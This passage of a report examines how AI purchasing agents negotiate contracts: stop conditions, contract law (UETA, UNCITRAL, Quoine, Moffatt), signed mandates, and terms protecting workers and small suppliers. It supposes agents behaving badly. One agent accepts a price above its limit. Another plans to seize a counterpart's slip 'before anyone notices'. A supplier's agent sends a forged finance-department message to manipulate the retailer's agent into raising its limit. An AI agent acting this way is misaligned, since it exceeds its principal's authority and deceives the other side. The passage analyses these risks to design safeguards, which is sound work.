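US stock exchanges introduced automatic trading pauses, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. After four halts in March 2020, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market.

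China had a worse experience with the rule it introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, prices hit the first threshold and then quickly the second, as investors hurried to sell before the market closed. Regulators then suspended the rule. Economists call this rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. It's hard to know how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

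Research on pauses in single stocks is also mixed. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found in 2019 that pauses on the Nasdaq exchange helped traders arrive at a new price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, a five-second pause in one futures contract came just before prices began to recover. Five seconds may be long enough to matter for automated traders, but a manager who has to read a contract needs much longer.

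For negotiating agents, the Chinese case is a reason not to announce exact thresholds or set a pause just before a final cut-off. But the comparison is limited, because an exchange stops everyone at once, while a retailer that pauses alone leaves the supplier free to sell its capacity to someone else. An online marketplace that hosts both agents could impose a common pause, but two companies that deal directly would have to agree on one.

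### A stop table for the packaging order

Suppose the retailer wants 1,000 units, has a budget of $100,000 and must order from its alternative supplier by noon on Friday. Its stop conditions could be:

| Trigger | Who checks | What follows | Open offers and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price above $100, or all commitments above budget | Program | Block the offer; walk away if the supplier's final price is still too high | The supplier's offer lapses |
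| All suppliers have given final answers | Program | Agent selects the best permitted offer; program checks it before acceptance | Decline the others |
| Another round might bring a better price | Agent, using past deals | Continue only if the chance exceeds the calculated threshold | Ask whether the current offer stays open |
| Ten rounds used | Program | Request a final offer, then accept it or walk away | Valid until the stated expiry |
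| Price moves less than 50 cents in three rounds | Program | Request a final offer | Earlier offers keep their expiry times |
| Thursday noon, one day before the ordering deadline | Program with a clock | Send the best offer and the alternative to the buyer; use the alternative if nobody answers by Friday at 11 | Ask the supplier to hold its offer until then |
| Orders from one supplier above $95,000 in a month | Program | Purchasing manager approves or refuses within four hours; silence means no | Supplier's offer stays open; no order yet |
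| A competitor's prices or plans | Program and second model | Pause and alert the lawyers; restart only with a fresh agent | Withdraw the retailer's offers |
| Sign of manipulation | Second model, then security staff | Cut off the agent's access and review the messages | Supplier remains bound until its offer expires |
| Less than two weeks' notice of shifts | Program reads the contract; person reviews unclear cases | Reject the clause and offer up to $3 more per unit; escalate if the supplier still refuses | No acceptance without a manager's written exception |
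| Order to stop from the retailer | Named manager gives it; program carries it out | Withdraw access to messages, orders and payments | Notify the supplier's agent and contact person; apply the unwinding plan |
| Notice that the supplier has halted its agent | Program | Pause and call the supplier's contact person | Supplier's offers lapse on notice; check orders under way |

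## Authority, contract terms and liability between the companies

A program should stop a retailer's agent from accepting a price above its limit, but the program can fail. Suppose the agent's limit is $100 per unit, it agrees to buy 1,000 units at $104 each, and the supplier starts production. Whether the retailer has to pay depends largely on what the supplier could have known about the limit.

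### Actual authority, apparent authority and software

A human buyer's signature on an order binds the company if the buyer had actual authority, meaning the company's permission. It also binds the company if the buyer had apparent authority, meaning that the company's own conduct, such as giving the buyer the title of purchasing manager, led the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer had permission. A limit on the buyer's permission defeats apparent authority if the supplier knows about it, but not if it was kept secret.

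A legal agent is a person who owes loyalty to the principal and can be sued for exceeding instructions. French law, as Clubic points out, has since 1804 defined the agent's mandate as a power that one person gives to another. An AI agent isn't a person, so courts and legislators mostly treat a negotiating program as a tool and its messages as the company's own.

Treating an AI agent as only a tool can be stricter for the company than the law on human agents. A human buyer can't create apparent authority just by claiming to be authorised, because the appearance of authority has to come from the employer. But if a program is only a tool, its message "I am authorised to pay $104" may count as the retailer's own statement.

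### The American statute

In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template for state legislation from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act uses "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review, and its official comments describe such a program as a tool with no will of its own.

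Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A company can't escape the contract by arguing that no human intended it, because according to the comments, the intention comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

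Section 10 covers changes and errors in transmission, such as an order for 100 units that arrives as an order for 1,000. If two companies agreed to use a checking procedure and only one followed it, that company can disregard an error that the other would have caught by following the procedure. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's machine can also withdraw if the machine offered no chance to correct it. The individual has to report the mistake promptly, return whatever they received and not have benefited from it.

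Neither rule helps the retailer, because the supplier received the $104 acceptance exactly as the agent sent it, and the agent itself made the mistake. The companies' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern such errors.

### The UN model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. A separate Commonwealth text, described in Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, is meant to make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL laws.

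Unlike the American act, the model law expressly covers systems that don't always produce the same output from the same input, which includes most agents built on language models. Under Article 7, any procedure the companies have agreed on determines whose action it was. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to whoever used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. According to the guide, relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This could matter to a small supplier that negotiates through an agent its customer provides, because the customer might control the settings.

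Article 8, which countries may leave out, is an exception for surprises. The other company can't rely on an agent's action if two conditions hold:

- The agent's own company could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other company knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected.

### Whose knowledge counts

The best-known court decision on mistakes in contracts made between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the platform ran short of orders. The platform's software wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought the cryptocurrency Ether for them at the best price available.

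One of the remaining sellers was a program run by B2C2, a trading firm. A B2C2 director had programmed it to ask for about 10 bitcoins per Ether when there were too few other orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades at roughly 250 times that rate, B2C2 sold 309 Ether for 3,092 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine had argued that the sales were invalid because the buyers were mistaken about the price. To decide whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, the majority asked whether the person who wrote its program knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

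The judges accepted that he was mainly protecting B2C2 and keeping the program running. They would also have taken into account anything he learned before the trades, because someone who notices a fault and lets the program continue may be taking advantage of it.

The majority also reasoned that the buyers' mistake concerned how the platform would work, not the terms of the sale. At common law, only a mistake about the terms can make a contract void on this ground. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed the trades to be reversed, because any reasonable trader who saw them would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

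B2C2's program was deterministic, so its programmer had in effect chosen the price in advance. Nobody at the packaging maker chooses a language model's offers in advance. The model's developer knows nothing about the order, and the sales staff who wrote the mandate may not be watching. *Quoine* leaves this case open, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how Singapore's courts might deal with it.

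The agent's written reasoning could become evidence. If the supplier's agent writes that the retailer's last message looks like a slip and that it should accept before anyone notices, a court might treat the note as the supplier's knowledge, or as output that no person knew about. If only human knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by keeping its staff out of the negotiation. Legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik raised a similar concern about the trial judgment in *Quoine*. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a company's state of mind, but left the matter to judges.

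### The airline's chatbot

An agent can also make a company liable by giving false information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot said he could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. A page linked from that answer ruled out refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable.

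The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

By the same reasoning, a packaging maker whose agent wrongly describes its board as safe for food couldn't defend itself by pointing to a correct data sheet elsewhere. But *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision about a consumer, and it doesn't bind other courts. A court might expect more checking from a retailer's purchasing department than from a bereaved passenger.

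### An acceptance at $104

If the supplier could not see the $100 limit, the retailer would probably have to pay $104. The retailer's agent formed a contract under section 14, and the supplier had no reason to suspect an error. Article 8 wouldn't help the retailer because its second condition isn't met, and the first is doubtful because agents sometimes exceeded their budgets in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The retailer would lose $4,000 on the order compared with its $100 alternative.

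A supplier may be unable to enforce a price so strange that it should have noticed the mistake. If the retailer's agent meant to offer $94 and wrote $940, the supplier could hardly believe the offer was genuine. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The buyer couldn't hold them to it, because he must have realised the mistake.

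Suppose the retailer had told the supplier in writing that its agent could not agree to more than $100. A human buyer would then have no apparent authority to agree to $104. A court could apply the same principle to software by analogy, and the retailer should have a much better case.

The law of mistake alone might still not help the retailer. Its agent meant to accept $104, so there was no mistake about the price. The retailer's only mistake was to believe that its agent would obey the limit, much as the buyers in *Quoine* believed that the platform would work. Under article 8, the supplier should now have known that the retailer didn't expect the acceptance, but the retailer must still show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to accept.

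An express term is safer, such as "An acceptance above $100 is not an acceptance by the retailer." The companies should sign it before their agents begin negotiating, because the supplier's staff may otherwise never have read it.

The term prevents a contract at $104, but it doesn't create one at $100, because the supplier never agreed to that price. The retailer could still ratify (approve afterwards) the $104 deal, and would want to if the market price had since risen to $110. If the retailer had a month to decide, it could wait to see which way prices moved while the supplier held the stock. The agreement should give the retailer a short period to ratify, such as one working day, and release the supplier if it doesn't.

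### What a signed mandate can prove

Disclosing the limit protects the retailer from a price of $104, but it lets the supplier hold out for almost $100. The retailer therefore has to prove its agent's authority without revealing its reservation price.

A digital signature can do part of this. The retailer signs a file with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the retailer and that nobody has changed it. The partner agent should be able to verify:

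- the company's legal name and the key its agent uses;
- the goods and terms the agent may negotiate;
- the start and end dates, and where to check whether the company has withdrawn the mandate;
- the person who can confirm an unusual order.

The reservation price, the real deadline, the alternative supplier, the value of each concession and any figure that reveals one of these must stay secret. A signed budget of $100,000 for an order of 1,000 units reveals a price limit of $100 per unit. The retailer could instead disclose a ceiling of $130 per unit, but the supplier could then rely on an acceptance at $125, which is above the retailer's real limit.

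A second signature solves more of the problem. The retailer gives a separate program a key that the language model can't use, and both companies agree that only orders signed with this key are binding. Before signing, the program compares the price with the retailer's secret $100 limit. It doesn't sign an order at $104, so the supplier knows there is no contract. If it signs an order at $91, the supplier learns only that $91 is acceptable. The program should run before the agent replies, and a blocked price should look like any other refusal, so that it doesn't reveal the limit.

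If this program wrongly signs at $104, the retailer should pay, because only the retailer could have prevented the mistake. The signature doesn't show that the agent understood its instructions or got a good price.

In the first version of the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs a "cart mandate" for specific goods at a specific price. A buyer who leaves the purchase to an agent signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. An intent mandate suits fixed-price sales better than negotiation, because a seller that can read it learns the buyer's limit.

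On 18 October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) reported on Anthropic's talks with law firms. According to NDTV Profit, the company is considering digitally signed documents that would let others verify a user's instructions, objectives and rules. Realtid compares such a document to a power of attorney. It attributes the idea to one person close to Anthropic, which declined to comment, so this is far from a finished product. A negotiating partner would most like to read the user's objectives, so a workable version would have to separate what the agent may do from what the user hopes to get.

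Most American states have had rules for decades on forming contracts through electronic agents, so Anthropic went too far when it wrote in April that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The claim is more accurate for an agent's duties to its own user, because the statutes on electronic contracts don't require an agent to be loyal, competent or honest about its mistakes.

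### Terms for a partner agent

A company can't give orders to its partner's agent, but it can require the partner to control that agent. People at both companies should sign these terms before the first negotiation, and neither agent should have permission to change them. A retailer might propose the following:

| Term in plain words | Failure it addresses | How a breach would be noticed | Who could enforce it |
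|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity and authority.** Each agent shows a current signed mandate. Only orders signed with the registered keys bind us. | Impostors; deals beyond an agent's limits | The signature check fails | Either company, by refusing the order |
| **Permitted subjects.** The agents may settle price, quantity, delivery and payment for packaging. Promises outside the signed order don't count. | Unauthorised promises, such as a larger order next quarter | A program finds a clause that isn't on the list | Either company |
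| **No passing of data to competitors.** You use what our agent tells yours only for our orders. | Leaks between rival customers | Access logs, an audit or a whistleblower | The company whose data leaked; competition authorities can act separately |
| **Records and audit.** We both keep signed logs for six years. An independent auditor may read them in a dispute. | No proof of what the agents agreed | The two logs differ or have gaps | Either company |
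| **Model changes.** You tell us ten working days before you change your agent's model or tools. | Earlier safety tests no longer apply | The version number or the agent's behaviour changes | The other company, by limiting orders until it has repeated its tests |
| **Stopping and unwinding.** Either of us may halt its agent by signed notice. We settle orders under way by an agreed schedule. | One agent continues after the other has stopped | The times in the two logs | Either company, by claiming the scheduled payment |
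| **Workers and customers.** No order may require less than two weeks' notice of shifts or use unsafe materials. Whoever changes an order late pays the workers' lost wages. | Deals that harm people outside the negotiation | Shift rosters, payslips, complaints and product tests | Either company; workers only if the contract or the law gives them that right |
| **Losses.** Each of us pays for our own agent's errors. If an agent deceives the other side, its company pays for the result. | Disputes over who pays; careless use of agents | An investigation after the loss | Either company, in court or arbitration |

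The term on competitors' data is probably the hardest to check. The retailer could give each supplier a different code name for the same product launch and watch whether one of them turns up elsewhere, but that wouldn't catch an agent that passed on the information in its own words. An auditor can do better by testing whether the supplier's agent starts each negotiation without access to other customers' messages. The term also doesn't protect either company from competition law if the data leaks.

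Good records help the company that keeps them. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them, and it offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the contract argument and accepted the passenger's figure. Negotiation logs also contain reservation prices, so an auditor, not the other company, should read them. Self-deleting messages are risky in the United States because, under section 8 of the uniform act, a sender that prevents the recipient from storing a message can't enforce it against the recipient.

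A supplier that rents a model over the internet may not know when the developer updates it, and so may be unable to give notice of the change. It should either buy access to a fixed version or promise to report changes as soon as it discovers them. New instructions can alter an agent as much as a new model can, so the supplier should also report that it has changed them, though it need not reveal its bargaining strategy.

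The companies should name the address where stop notices must be sent. Under the American act, a message normally counts as received once it reaches the system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has seen it. This is another reason to require notice to a named person as well.

### Who pays for a mistake

It makes sense for the retailer to bear the loss at $104, because it could have blocked the price and the supplier could not. The rule on checking procedures in section 10 follows the same principle by putting the loss on the company that failed to use the agreed check. UNCITRAL likewise starts from the position that a company bears the risk of its own system's output.

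The result should be different when one agent manipulates the other. Suppose the supplier's agent sends a message that appears to come from the retailer's finance department and raises the limit to $110. The retailer's agent then accepts $108. The retailer could sue for fraud, but it would normally have to prove that somebody at the supplier knew the message was false, and perhaps nobody did. If the contract puts the loss on the company whose agent sent the message, the retailer can prove its claim with the log alone.

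A company may be unable to pay for all the harm its agent causes. If the packaging maker earns $10 per unit on 1,000 units, it gains $10,000, but a claim for the retailer's lost Christmas sales could be many times that. The companies could limit ordinary claims to the value of the order, about $91,000, without limiting claims for injuries or deliberate leaks. In the UK, a contract can't exclude a company's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence anyway.

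The retailer may also have a claim against its agent's vendor. The model law leaves such claims to other law, and software contracts often limit them, for example to one year's fees. If the annual fee is $30,000 and the loss is $100,000, the retailer bears $70,000 even if the vendor was entirely at fault. The retailer should compare that exposure with how much it allows the agent to commit.

### Can workers enforce the terms?

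Usually only the companies that sign a contract can enforce it. This seriously weakens the term on shift notice, because both companies may profit from ignoring it. If the retailer accepts a discount in return for last-minute changes, neither company has a reason to sue.

Workers for Walmart's foreign suppliers sued Walmart in the United States, arguing that the labour standards in its supply contracts were partly for their benefit and that Walmart had promised to monitor the factories. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected the claim. Walmart had reserved the right to inspect its suppliers but had not promised to do so, and the court found that the suppliers' promises to Walmart gave the workers no claim against Walmart.

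In England, a 1999 law lets a person outside a contract enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit them and nothing in the contract shows otherwise. The contract has to identify them, but a description such as "workers employed on this order" would be enough. Many commercial contracts routinely exclude these rights, so the retailer's lawyers would have to delete that exclusion as well as add the protection.

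Companies may object that this exposes them to unpredictable lawsuits. They can reduce the risk by promising a defined sum, with a term such as "A worker who loses a shift because of a late change may claim the wages for that shift from the company that made the change." The supplier should display the term at the factory in the workers' language so that they know about it.

A union can enforce such promises better than a single worker who fears dismissal. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse in 2013, more than 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement with unions on building safety in Bangladesh. As parties, the unions could take a brand to arbitration. In one case, a brand agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million towards repairs and related costs. The retailer and its packaging supplier could similarly make a union a party to the term on shifts, without giving it a role in setting prices.

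Customers depend less on the contract between the companies. If unsafe packaging injures someone, product liability law often gives them a claim, whether or not an AI agent chose the material.

### What a small supplier can obtain

A small packaging maker can rarely change a large retailer's terms. But if it answers the retailer's agent by hand, American law may give it some protection that the retailer can't remove by contract. Suppose a sole trader types $8 instead of $80 and the retailer's agent accepts immediately. Under section 10, the trader can withdraw if the agent offered no chance to correct the price and the trader meets the other conditions. The retailer can avoid such disputes by showing the full offer and asking for confirmation. If the supplier uses its own agent, this protection doesn't cover that agent's mistakes.

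Some laws also limit what a powerful buyer may demand. EU rules on unfair trading practices ban certain late payments and short-notice cancellations, but they protect suppliers of farm and food products, not box makers. German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even in contracts between companies. A supplier may hesitate to use these protections against a customer that buys half its output.

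The best requests are therefore those that put little burden on the retailer. The supplier can ask for a copy of the negotiation log, a named contact, a fixed period during which offers stay open, and a rule on agents' errors that applies equally to both sides. A trade association could draft model terms, as long as its members don't use the process to coordinate prices.

If the retailer insists on the right to cancel without compensation, the supplier can at least price that risk. Suppose the printed board costs $25 per unit and there is a 10% chance that the retailer will cancel after the supplier has bought it. The expected loss is $2.50 per unit, so the supplier's agent should raise its floor from $80 to $82.50, or offer the lower price only if the retailer promises to pay for the board.
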